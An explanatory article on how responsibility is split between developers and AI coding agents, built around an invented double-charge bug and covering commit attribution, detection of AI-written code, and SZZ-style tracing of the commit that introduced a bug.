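# Dividing responsibility between people and AI for jointly written software changes

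## How people and AI agents produce a software change

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI or OpenAI Codex, is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and submits changes to a software project with limited human direction. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) describes it as a large language model joined to a "generic coding harness", the program through which the model reads files and runs commands. People still decide what they want changed, and usually a person also decides whether the result goes live. When such a change fails, several contributors were involved, so asking whose mistake it was raises separate questions about who wrote which parts, what triggered the failure, who was careless, and who owes whom an explanation or a refund. These questions often have different answers when an agent is involved,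 whereas a programmer working alone was often the answer to all of them.

Agents now write a large share of the code in software changes. On the code-hosting site GitHub, more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge edits into a shared codebase) in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's own merged code as of May 2026. The two figures measure different things, since GitHub counts pull requests by how they began, regardless of what people did to them afterwards, while Anthropic counts merged lines that it can attribute to Claude and concedes that its attribution has gaps.

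### From prompt to production

An invented example shows how the work divides. Dana is a developer at an online shop whose checkout code calls an outside payment service. Sometimes a call times out after 30 seconds without a reply, and the shop loses the sale. Dana starts a coding agent on her laptop and asks it to make the code retry payment calls that time out.

The developer's request, or prompt, is the first human contribution to the change, and how long it is kept depends on where the agent runs. The Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers. As GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains, anyone with access to the repository (the project's store of code and history) can read the session log by default, and users can archive a session but cannot delete it. Copilot sessions on a developer's own machine are shared only if the developer chooses, and the developer can delete them. Claude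 Code, which also runs locally, keeps its chat transcripts for 30 days unless the user changes the setting, according to *Claude Code Configuration*.

The agent then makes the change, which might once have taken a programmer an afternoon. It searches the codebase for the function that sends payments, wraps the call in a loop that retries it once, writes a few tests and runs them. Dana can interrupt with further instructions at any point, so both she and the agent may shape the code. This stage produces the edited files and a log of the agent's reasoning and tool use, though the log may not be kept permanently.

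The next step is the commit, a recorded set of edits stored with an author name and a message. Dana lets the agent make the commit, which has her name on it and the agent's underneath. Claude Code by default commits under the developer's name and adds a "Co-authored-by" line for itself, as *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) describes, though a user can switch that line off. Copilot's cloud agent is instead listed as the author, with the person who set the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit message would also include a link to the session log. The author field can therefore differ even when the person and the agent divided the work in the same way, which is one reason to read authorship records with care.

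Dana opens a pull request, which collects the description of the change, the line-by-line differences and any comments. Automated checks usually run at this point. By default, a person has to start them for Copilot's pull requests because the workflows that run them may have access to secrets, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

Ravi, a colleague, reviews the change. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work, so somebody else has to look. The shop has the same rule for all its code, and that is how Ravi comes into the story. He reads the differences, sees a short loop and passing tests, and approves. An approval is the recorded act by which a reviewer lets a pull request be merged. It preserves his name and the time, and very little about what he checked. (Some organisations add a machine here as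 well: at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge.)

Dana merges the pull request into the shared codebase. If the project uses squash merging, which replaces all the commits in a pull request with a single new one, this step can destroy evidence. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), which searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents, concludes that squash merges erase the agent's name from the commit record for tools such as Codex and Cursor. A script then deploys the merged version to the production system, the servers that customers use, and a deployment log records the version and the time. Deployment may happen without any action by a person.

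After that, the code is live, and other people and agents keep editing the code around it. Each later edit has its own prompt or keystrokes, commit and approval, and the next developer doesn't have to know why the earlier lines were written as they were.

Dana and Ravi split the work much as other developers say they would. Ververs and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about who should do what. Among 171 agent users, 86% said the final judgment that a change is ready to ship should belong mainly or wholly to the human, and 66% said the agent should do most or all of the implementing and testing. They were divided on who should review a change for gaps and risks: 36% leaned towards the human, 36% leaned towards the agent, and the rest chose an equal split. The percentages are rough because the respondents came through the researchers' own networks and LinkedIn groups.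 The survey also measured what developers think is right, which may differ from what they do.

### The double charge

Dana's change has a flaw. A timeout on a payment call shows only that the shop received no reply. The request may have been lost on the way, in which case trying again is right. Or the payment service may have received it and be working slowly, in which case a second request would make a second purchase.

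The usual way to prevent a duplicate charge is a unique request key. The shop generates a random string for each purchase and sends it with every attempt to pay. If the payment service has already received that key, it returns the result of the first attempt without charging again. The agent left the key out. Its tests used a stand-in for the payment service that ignored the first call and accepted the second. They checked that the order went through, and it did. The stand-in held no customer accounts, so no test could have revealed an extra charge.

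For three weeks nothing happens, because every payment that reaches the service takes well under 30 seconds. Then Omar, who works on checkout speed, notices that when the payment service hangs, shoppers see a frozen page for half a minute. He cuts the timeout from 30 seconds to 2 in a one-line commit, typing the new number himself.

Suppose a payment takes five seconds. The shop sends the request, gets no response for two seconds and sends it again. The payment service treats the two requests as unrelated. The second happens to go through quickly, and the shop confirms the order three seconds in. Two seconds later the first request completes as well, and the shopper is charged twice for one order. The same thing happens to every shopper whose payment is slow enough.

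If Dana's agent was Claude Code on its default settings, whoever investigates has about nine days left to save the transcript containing her request.

### Five questions about one failure

*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), a short research note, analyses a simpler failure. A developer asks a language model for a feature, and the model includes the expression 1 / 0 in the code. The developer reads the change without much attention and approves it. When a student tries to enrol, the program divides by zero and crashes. Camargo argues that the model produced the expression and that reviewing it "did not change who produced it". An investigation still has to find out which controls should have caught the expression, who owed the student a working service and who must restore it, and "each question can have a different answer".

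The note is based on a hypothetical case and offers no new data, but its argument doesn't need any. It also comes close to Dana's problem. For an enrolment service, Camargo wants more than proof that "the retry handler executes", including evidence that "Retrying causes no duplicate enrollment or charge". The agent's tests showed that the handler executes but did not settle whether retrying causes duplicates.

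His example doesn't distinguish the change that introduced the defect from the change that made the program fail. A division by zero fails whenever the program reaches it, and his example involves only one change, so that change did both. In the double charge, these were two commits, made three weeks apart by different people. Five questions help keep this distinction clear.

The agent wrote the retry loop, and Omar wrote the 2. Dana directed the work and Ravi read it, but by Camargo's reasoning neither activity makes a person the producer of the lines. He compares the developer to an art director, who can shape a picture without making every mark. Such direction is a real contribution, but it is different from writing the code.

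The commit that carries Dana's name introduced the defect, a retry without a key, which was in production for three weeks before it did any harm. An engineer who starts from the complaints and asks what changed just before them will instead find Omar's commit, which set a two-second timeout. With the key in place, that timeout would have caused the shop some needless repeat requests and cost the shoppers nothing, even if two seconds is too short for a payment.

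The failure had several but-for causes, meaning events without which it would not have happened. The missing key, the shorter timeout and Dana's request all qualify. Ravi's approval does too, if his refusal would have kept the loop out of production. The causes can be traced back further, to how the agent's developer trained the model. Camargo argues that such tracing adds to the causal history but does not mean that everyone in it bears the same responsibility. To assign responsibility, he requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied, and evidence connecting the two.

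Fault is conduct that falls short of the care a person or organisation owed, so the agent can't be at fault, however bad its code. The people can be, but the commit history alone can't show which of them were. The payment service's manual may tell developers to send a key with every retry, and Dana may never have opened it. Ravi may be the team's payments specialist, or he may have had forty pull requests to clear before lunch because the shop had nobody else to review them. Omar may have changed the number without checking what the code does when time runs out, or he may have checked, read in a commit message that retries were safe, and reasonably believed it. The fault lies in a different place in each case, and in some cases the shop's way of organising review looks worse than anything an individual did.

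The question of who must answer or pay covers two duties. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences, and liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss. The shoppers dealt with the shop, so they will expect it to return the extra money whichever employee made the mistake. Inside the shop, the person who has to explain the incident may be Dana, or a manager who never saw the code. Developers seem to treat this question separately from the others. Nearly all respondents to a survey by Ververs and colleagues agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes, and the agent users among them also overwhelmingly agreed that errors in agent-written code can come from the agent, the human or both. Camargo cites a similar finding by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, whose 30 participants felt less that the code was theirs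 as the AI's contribution grew, while their willingness to be accountable for production systems stayed fairly stable.

On one plausible account, the agent wrote the code, Dana's commit introduced the defect, that commit and Omar's together caused the double charges, Ravi was at fault, and the shop pays. These answers can change separately. If Dana had typed the loop herself, also without a key, the author would be different but the bug-introducing commit would be the same. If Ravi had asked about duplicate payments and Dana had assured him that the service handled them, much of the fault would move from him to her, while the code and its history would stay the same. If the agent's vendor had agreed by contract to cover such losses, the vendor would finally bear the cost, and the other four answers would not change. If Omar had never touched the timeout, the shop's code would still contain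 the same defect, introduced by the same commit, but it would not have caused a failure yet.

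## Which lines an AI wrote

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, stores an author's name and email address with every commit. It copies them from the settings on the machine that makes the commit and does not check them. This worked well enough when the person who committed a change had usually typed it. Dana is listed as the author of her commit, although the agent typed nearly every line of the change.

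Toolmakers have since added finer authorship records, which show which person, agent or model produced which lines. These range from a separate account for the agent to a log of every edit. All of them depend on software recording authorship as the code is written. Without such a record, an investigator can only guess from the text of the change, and guessing is much less reliable than the headline figures suggest.

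### Accounts and co-author lines

An AI agent's work is easiest to find when the agent has its own account. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories and identified the work of Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules by their account names. They identified Claude Code's work by searching for its "Co-authored-by" line. They left out OpenAI's Codex because neither an account name nor a "Co-authored-by" line identified its commits.

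Searching only for an agent's account can miss most of its commits. In a snapshot of public code from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by looking for either the agent's account or its standard lines in commit messages. With the account alone, they would have found 28,154 of these (3.3%) and ranked Claude Code fifth among agents instead of second. Even the larger number is a minimum, because a commit looks like any other if the developer removed the line.

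Counting pull requests makes Codex look far more active than Claude Code, but counting commits suggests the opposite. AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, lists 814,522 by Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code up to July 2025, while Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits.

A co-author line is ordinary text at the end of a commit message, which a developer can add, reword or delete. Claude Code lets users replace its line with any text, as Horikawa and colleagues note, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its line off. The line also covers the whole commit, so the one on Dana's commit would look the same if the agent had written only the tests. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, they had to separate commits that an agent had written from human commits that only had an agent's name at the bottom.

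Whether a commit credits an AI as co-author often depends on a default setting. In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, gained a setting that adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits containing AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the setting was off at first, but in April a Microsoft product manager proposed turning it on for everyone. Heise online's *WTF* explains that the new default added the line whenever a developer used any Copilot feature for a change, even an inline completion, which suggests the next few words as the developer types. Some users deleted the line but found it back in the message after publishing. Others found it on commits they had written with Copilot disabled. Microsoft later reversed the change. Horikawa and colleagues count three consecutive releases in which the default changed.

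Developers had to correct these false credits by hand. One project on the code server of 3GPP, the organisation behind mobile phone standards, opened a ticket, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to replace a message in which the editor had named Copilot by accident. The presence of a Copilot line on a commit from that spring, or its absence from one made the previous winter, is therefore weak evidence of whether Copilot wrote any of the code.

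Defaults may also explain much of a large gap in how often developers credit their tools. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, classified 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 and found explicit credit, such as "generated by", in 80.5% of the commits associated with Claude and 9.0% of those associated with Copilot. Claude Code adds a credit line unless the user opts out, while Visual Studio Code had no setting to add one for Copilot until after the study ended. Many developers may therefore never have made the strategic choice Kraishan describes, in which they weigh openness against the scrutiny it may bring. Claude Code's default may also explain much of the growth in explicit credit, from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025, since the tool arrived in the middle of that period.

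The 9% also doesn't measure the share of Copilot users who disclose their use, because Kraishan found the commits by searching messages for the names of AI tools, which excluded developers who used Copilot without mentioning it. Many of the commits in the sample were about a tool, with messages like "add copilot integration", and such bare mentions made up 65% of the total. The description of the sample is also somewhat inconsistent, since Kraishan reports keeping only repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) but lists 93% of the commits as coming from repositories with fewer. The study is good evidence that disclosure differs a lot from tool to tool, but it can't show how much AI use goes undisclosed.

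### Recording each line

To know which lines an agent wrote, somebody has to record them as the agent edits the file. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the company behind the Cursor coding tool, proposes a common format for these records but does not supply a product that creates them.

A trace record has an identifier, a time and a list of files. For each file, it lists the conversations with an agent that contributed to the file and the ranges of lines that each conversation produced, such as lines 42 to 67. The record can also include the commit, the exact model and a link to the conversation. A range may have a content hash, a short code computed from its text, so that a tool can recognise the same passage after somebody moves it to another file. The format allows four types of contributor: human, AI, mixed (a person edited AI output, or an AI edited a person's code) and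 unknown.

Line numbers change when somebody inserts a line above them, so the specification ties them to a particular commit. To look up a line, a developer runs git blame, a command that shows the last commit to change each line, then opens the trace record for that commit and file and finds the range containing the line. If the last commit only changed the spacing, the lookup identifies whoever made that change, even if someone else wrote the code.

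The format has few requirements. A valid record can contain no authorship information beyond the fact that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. Cursor also lets toolmakers decide where to store the records and how to handle them when developers merge commits or rearrange the project's history.

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, uses its own format to record which lines an AI wrote. It hooks into the agent's tool calls and takes a snapshot, called a checkpoint, around each edit. It compares each checkpoint with the previous one, then marks lines that changed during an agent's edit as AI-written and lines that changed between the agent's edits as human-written. When the developer commits, Git AI condenses the checkpoints into an authorship log and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, which is text that Git stores alongside a commit without altering it.

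Newer versions of Git AI also link each line to the message that led to it. Cunniffe explains in *Shipping Message-level Attribution* that one session with an agent might produce 10,000 lines across dozens of files, and that each of those lines used to point to the entire transcript. Git AI redacts the transcripts and saves them outside Git, so a copy of the codebase includes the labels but not the conversations. If Dana's shop had installed the tool before she started and kept the separate store, an investigator could still look up her request after Claude Code had deleted its own transcript.

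A third approach matches text. *Agent Blame* (Varadarajan, 2026) describes a tool by the company Mesa that computes two hashes for every line an agent adds, one of the exact text and one that ignores spacing. At commit time, the tool hashes the newly added lines and looks for matches. An exact match gets a confidence of 1.0, and a match that differs only in spacing gets 0.95. A line without a match gets no AI label. Varadarajan designed the matching on the view that labeling a person's code as AI-written is worse than missing some of the agent's.

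### One line from edit to merge

Suppose Dana's agent opens its retry loop with the line `for i in range(2):`, which in Python means "do the following twice". Dana thinks `i` is a poor name, so she changes the line to `for attempt in range(2):` before committing. Later she squash-merges her branch.

The agent wrote the loop and its limit, and Dana wrote one word. Under Agent Trace, the line is mixed. Git AI works with whole lines, so by its rules Dana's edit makes the line human. Mesa's tool finds no match for either hash of the new text and leaves the line unmarked, as it does with human lines. The co-author line in the commit message credits both Dana and the agent with the whole change.

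The same edit can also lead to a different recorded author depending on when Dana makes it. Suppose she renames the variable a day later, while resolving a conflict with a colleague's edits during a rebase, which replays her commits on top of newer code. Git AI then matches the altered line back to the agent and keeps the AI label.

When a line has two authors, there is no single correct author for the tools to identify. But anyone who reports a percentage of AI-written lines has adopted one of these rules, and edits like Dana's are common. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code's pull requests in which 45.1% of the merged ones had undergone further changes.

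The next line of the file calls the payment service. A colleague wrote it years before Dana's request. The agent had to indent it by four spaces to put it inside the loop, and Git shows an indented line as one deletion and one addition. A tool that credits the agent with every added line will therefore credit it with the payment call.

When GitHub squashes Dana's commits, it replaces them with a new commit that has a different identifier. Unless some program copies the notes across, they stay with the original commits, which are no longer part of the main codebase. Mesa's tool copies them with an automatic job that runs on GitHub at every merge and matches the lines by their content. Git AI combines the logs of the squashed commits into one. Git AI says on its product page, *Agent Blame. Track AI-code in your repos*, that attribution survives "everything Git throws at it". In its release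 notes, though, it lists a fix to keep notes on the right commits after squash merges, and acknowledges that in repositories receiving about 1,000 commits an hour, a developer's attempt to share notes can fail because so many others are pushing at once.

Sharing notes takes some setup even in a small project. Varadarajan points out that developers have to push and fetch them explicitly or configure Git to do it. If Dana never pushed hers, Ravi has no line-level record when he reviews the change, and Mesa's tool correctly displays "unknown".

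Pasting AI-written code bypasses the recording. If Dana had asked a chatbot in her browser for a retry loop and copied the answer into her editor, no agent would have edited the file and no hook would have run. Mesa's tool would leave the pasted lines unmarked. Git AI would treat them as a change between agent edits and mark them as human. That is worse than leaving them unmarked, because a later reader can't distinguish that label from one based on evidence.

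Without a record of which lines an AI wrote, people rely on suspicion. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent's signature on any commit. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and over 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had only supplied autocompletion. The public evidence doesn't establish who was right.

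### Guessing from the text

A classifier trained on known examples might identify AI-written changes better than a suspicious maintainer. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained one on 33,580 pull requests by five agents and 6,618 that the AIDev dataset lists as human. Ghaleb first removed whatever openly identified the agents, including co-author lines, vendors' templates and links, and the tools' names, so that the classifier had to rely on style.

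Precision, recall and F1 measure how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are an agent's. Recall is the share of the agents' items that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. AgenTag reached an F1 of 0.89 at telling agents from people on a balanced sample, with equal numbers of each.

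The code contributed little to this result. F1 was 0.85 using only the pull request's title and description and 0.65 using only the code, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Agents differ from people, and from each other, mainly in how they describe their changes. Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code's typical commit message had 231 characters after Ghaleb removed its credit lines, while no other agent's typical message had more than 58. Earlier research found that human programmers, by contrast, can be identified by their coding style.

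Part of the 0.89 might reflect differences between projects, because the human pull requests in AIDev come from more popular repositories than the agents' pull requests do. Ghaleb tested for this by using only repositories that contained both human and agent pull requests, and by training and testing on different repositories. The version that uses titles and descriptions still scored 0.81.

Ghaleb also found open evidence of an agent, such as a "Generated with" line or a link to a session, in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 "human" pull requests, which AIDev had labelled by the account that submitted them. The true share of agent-assisted pull requests among them is at least 5% and probably higher. The classifier never saw this evidence, but it appeared in 39% of the "human" pull requests that the classifier rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's. Anyone who uses such labels to compare the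 defect rates of AI and human code will count some of the agents' work as human.

Real repositories don't contain equal numbers of human and agent pull requests or commits. Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of them written by agents, again with the signatures removed. Their best detector, a simple one that weighs the words in the commit message and code change, had an AUC of 0.859. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its precision was only 0.332, with a recall of 0.497.

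The reason is arithmetic. Out of 1,000 commits, agents wrote 59 and people wrote 941. The detector catches 49.7% of the agents' commits, which is 29, and misses 30. If those 29 make up 33.2% of everything it flags, it flags 88 commits in total, and the other 59 are people's. Those 59 false alarms are only 6.3% of the human commits. There are simply so many human commits that a low error rate produces twice as many false alarms as hits. In general:

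precision = (recall × agent share) / (recall × agent share + false-alarm rate × human share)

If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same while the agents' share changes, 1,000 commits come out as follows.

| Agents' share of commits | Agent commits caught | Agent commits missed | Human commits flagged | Precision | Agents' share of unflagged commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 62 | 7% | 0.5% |
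| 5.9% | 29 | 30 | 59 | 33% | 3% |
| 20% | 99 | 101 | 50 | 66% | 12% |
| 50% | 249 | 251 | 31 | 89% | 35% |

The detector that was wrong about two flags in three would be right about nearly nine in ten on a balanced sample, so AgenTag's 0.89 can't be carried over to a project where agents do a small part of the work. As agents write more, a flag becomes more reliable even if the detector doesn't improve, but the lack of a flag becomes less reliable. When agents write half the commits, a third of the unflagged commits are theirs.

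Something like the first half of this happened during the study. Horikawa and colleagues trained one detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. As Claude Code's share of the commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, the detector's precision on that agent rose from 0.028 to 0.320. Its recall did not exceed 0.091 in any later month.

Some of the false alarms may be correct detections. Horikawa and colleagues labelled a commit "human" if it had no recognised signature, so they would have counted it as an error when the detector correctly flagged an agent's commit that had lost its signature. They don't know how much this distorts their results, or in which direction.

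The detectors mostly pick up length. In the median repository, a typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared only commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600, and to 0.533 when its only input was the code change. A developer who tells the agent to keep its messages short removes most of the evidence. People's own messages have also been getting longer.

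Detectors trained on some agents also don't reliably recognise others. With Claude Code left out of the training data, the word-based detector's AUC for that agent was 0.524, barely better than chance. A much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, did only about as well as the simple detectors when given 16 labelled examples, reaching an AUC of 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detector scores can help maintainers decide which commits to look at first, but that a project that needs to know who wrote a change should require contributors to disclose this when they commit it. A flag with these odds is not enough evidence to accuse anyone over a single disputed change, such as the media player's or Dana's.

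### What a complete record would leave open

Even if the shop knew who wrote every character in its code, it could not name an author for the defect, because the defect is a missing request key that nobody typed. Neither the colleague's old payment call nor the agent's loop was faulty on its own. The call was fine without a key as long as the shop sent each payment once, and the loop would have been fine around a call that had a key.

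The record also would not show why shoppers paid twice, because it contains nothing about how the code behaves. To explain that, the investigator has to know what the loop does when a payment takes longer than the two-second timeout. Cursor expressly leaves legal ownership and judgments about the quality of contributions out of Agent Trace's scope.

Dana's conversation with the agent would be more useful for judging fault than the list of authors. If she had asked for retries that never charge a customer twice, and the agent had left out the key anyway, she would at least have thought of the danger. If she had only asked for retries, the investigator would want to know whether she should have thought of it. Each line has the same author in both cases. Cunniffe concedes that transcripts don't show what the developer accepted or overrode, what came up in code review or what later failed in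 production. Dana's transcript wouldn't show whether Ravi noticed that the key was missing, or whether anyone had told him to look for it.

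## Which change introduced the defect

Even when a defect is something nobody typed, some version of the code was the first to have it. The shop's repository contains every version of the payment code, so somebody can look for that one. Developers often start with git blame, and researchers studying thousands of defects use SZZ, an algorithm built on the same command. Both start from existing lines of code, which makes a defect like a missing request key harder to trace.

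### Git blame, line by line

Git blame prints a file with a label in front of every line. The label gives the shortened identifier of the last commit to change the line, that commit's author and date, and the line number. For a simplified version of the shop's payment function, the output after Omar's change might look like this:

```
5d20b9c1 (Lena 2022-03-08 1) def charge(order):
e7714fa0 (Omar 2026-10-05 2)     timeout = 2
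9be3d150 (Dana 2026-09-14 3)     for attempt in range(2):
9be3d150 (Dana 2026-09-14 4)         reply = pay(order, timeout)
9be3d150 (Dana 2026-09-14 5)         if reply: return reply
```

Lena wrote the original function. Omar's name is on line 2 because he changed 30 to 2. The last three lines show Dana's name because the agent committed under her account, and git blame prints a commit's author but not its co-author line. If the shop had used Copilot's cloud agent, which commits as the author, those lines would show Copilot's name.

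By default, git blame counts the agent's indenting of Lena's payment call on line 4 as a change. With the `-w` option listed in Git's manual, it ignores spacing and would attribute line 4 to Lena's 2022 commit. Other options trace lines that somebody moved or copied from elsewhere. Git's *blame options* also include `--ignore-rev`, which skips a particular commit, such as one that reformatted the whole project, and shows who changed each line before that. The name on a line therefore depends partly on what the user counts as a change.

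No setting makes git blame show missing code. The manual warns that the output doesn't include deleted or replaced lines, and recommends searching the history for a piece of text to find the commits that added or removed it. In the shop, that search would find nothing because nobody ever wrote the request key.

### From a fix back to a commit

A developer who runs git blame has to know which line to look at. SZZ takes the lines from the fix, on the assumption that whatever a developer had to change to repair a defect is what caused it. The algorithm has the initials of its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, who built it for CVS, an older version-control system with a similar command. It works as follows:

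1. Find a commit that fixes a reported bug, usually by looking for the report's number in the commit message.
2. List the old lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Run git blame on those lines in the version just before the fix. The commits it returns are the candidates.
4. Discard candidates that are unlikely to have caused the bug, such as those made after somebody had already reported it.

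Even the first step, linking a change to a bug report, can go wrong. The commit message "Updated copyrights to 2004" contains a number that could be a bug report's, so the algorithm also checks the wording of the message and the details of the report. One developer on the Eclipse project mistyped a digit in a bug number and so referred to an unrelated bug.

Śliwerski and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a fix that touched three old lines, which developers had last changed on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June 2003. The bug report was from 3 April, so only the February change, a division by zero, could have caused the bug. (The algorithm keeps a later candidate in some cases, for example if it was itself an attempted fix.)

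A "fix-inducing" change is one that a fix later undoes. This definition describes only what happened to the text, so a change can fit it without having been a mistake. The term that later became common, "bug-introducing commit", implies that the change also introduced a defect.

Later variants keep the same basic structure, according to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), and are mainly meant to shorten the list of candidates. *LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main ones. AG-SZZ ignores comments, blank lines and cosmetic edits. MA-SZZ also skips merges and similar bookkeeping, and RA-SZZ skips refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. R-SZZ keeps only the most recent of AG-SZZ's candidates, while L-SZZ keeps the one that changed the most lines. The method proposed in that paper, also called LLM4SZZ, uses a language model to pick out the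 suspicious statements and, if the model seems to understand the bug, to judge the candidates too.

### Three repairs of the double charge

At least three small edits would stop the double charges that the shop's customers are complaining about.

The quickest fix is to restore the 30-second timeout on line 2. SZZ then runs git blame on the line this fix replaced and returns Omar's commit. The complaints stop, but the loop still has no request key, so the next payment that takes longer than 30 seconds could cause another double charge.

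A better fix edits the payment call on line 4 so that it also sends the key: `pay(order, timeout, order.key)`. With this fix, SZZ returns the right commit, the one under Dana's name, but only because the agent happened to indent that line. A variant that ignores spacing, such as AG-SZZ, would skip that commit and return Lena's from 2022, when the call needed no key. Skipping it would be a mistake because indentation determines what is inside a loop in Python, so the four added spaces changed what the program does.

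Comparing the code word by word doesn't help either, because this fix only adds a word to the call. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a fix that changed `return locked;` to `return !locked;`. The algorithm could trace the old line when it worked with whole lines, but it had no old symbol to trace when it worked with individual symbols, because the fix only inserted an exclamation mark.

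A third developer might leave the call unchanged and insert `set_request_key(order.key)` above the loop. This has the same effect for shoppers as the second repair, but it deletes no lines, so SZZ returns no commit.

If somebody sensibly restores the timeout and edits the call in the same commit, SZZ returns Omar's commit and Dana's. AG-SZZ returns Omar's and Lena's instead. From those two, R-SZZ keeps Omar's because it is newer, and L-SZZ keeps Lena's because it is bigger. Neither choice depends on what the commits did, and both miss the one that introduced the defect. Whoever writes the fix therefore largely decides who is named, probably without realising it.

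### How often tracing fails

In *AgenticSZZ*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how often git blame leads to the right commit in real projects. They used 2,102 fixes whose developers had named the 2,272 earlier commits that introduced the bugs. The fixes came from the Linux kernel, five Apache projects and 295 other GitHub repositories.

| Where the bug-introducing commit was | Share |
|---|---|
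| Among the commits that git blame returned | 57.2% |
| Earlier in the history than those commits | 10.3% |
| Between those commits and the fix | 17.7% |
| Out of reach, because the fix only added lines | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

The 57.2% overstates how well git blame works, because in more than a third of those cases it returned several commits and someone would still have had to choose among them. It returned only the correct commit in about 36% of all cases. Results also varied by project, with git blame finding 65.5% of the commits in the GitHub repositories but 46.5% in the Apache projects. The Linux kernel supplied 71% of all the fixes.

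Git blame can't find the commit that introduced a bug if the fix only adds lines or if it changes different files from that commit. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on the Linux kernel in which the first kind made up 17.47% of fixes and the second another 7.20%. Any method that relies on git blame alone therefore fails on almost a quarter of the kernel's fixes.

One workaround is to run git blame on the two lines above and the two lines below each addition. Shi and colleagues found that this recovered 54% of the bug-introducing commits behind fixes that only add lines. In the shop, the neighbours of a line inserted above the loop are lines 1 to 4, so the workaround returns Lena's, Omar's and Dana's commits. These include the right commit, but also commits by everyone else who has worked on the function.

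These are defects of omission, in which the flaw is something missing from the code. Higo and colleagues tested them separately, using small artificial repositories in which they had planted the bugs and so knew where each one began. They ran four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 repositories. Seventeen contained bugs of omission or deletion, and no configuration solved any of them. In the 14 where the fix only added code, none returned a commit. The artificial histories can't show how common such defects are, but the failures follow from how the tools work, because they trace the old lines that a fix changes and a fix that only adds code has none.

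The problem would not have been visible in this benchmark's overall scores. PyDriller, one of the four tools, solved 161 of the 279 cases, while a rule that always picks a repository's second commit solved 160. They had only 97 solved cases in common, so PyDriller was doing something quite different from the rule. Still, a total score is a poor guide to whether a tool would work on a bug like the shop's.

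### Letting an AI investigate

A language model can read the fix, work out what went wrong and search the history for the change that caused it, rather than following a fixed procedure. Several research groups tried this in 2026, and it worked much better than blaming lines.

Shi and colleagues gave a model a map of related commits, including some that git blame had missed, and let it choose which to read. The model found the right commit for 182 of the fixes that only added lines, where git blame finds none by definition. When the right commit lay elsewhere in the history, the model found it in only 125 of several hundred cases.

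Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, collected every earlier commit to the files that a fix changed and had Claude Code search them. The agent reduced the fix to a few short search terms, searched for them and read the matches. On a set of Linux fixes, this method achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best previous method and 0.54 for the original 2005 algorithm.

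The model might have memorized the answers from its training data, so Risse and Böhme ran an earlier version of their method on 100 Linux fixes published after that data ended. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 on the older fixes. Giving the older method the same model barely helped, so most of the improvement seems to come from letting the model search freely.

Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave the agent still more freedom. They gave Claude Code the fix and a copy of the whole repository up to that fix, then asked which commits had introduced the bug, without telling it how to search. The test covered 79 fixes in Java projects, with three runs for each. They cut off internet access and removed clues from the fix's message, such as one developer's apology for having introduced the bug.

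Claude Code reached an F1 of 0.771, compared with 0.696 for Risse and Böhme's method and 0.392 for the original SZZ, which returned 134 wrong commits along with 52 right ones. An average investigation took 50 seconds and cost 17 cents. Only 1.3% of the agent's Git commands were git blame. It usually listed the history first, then opened the commits that looked relevant. Removing all the commit messages made it slower but lowered its F1 only to 0.751, a difference that could be due to chance.

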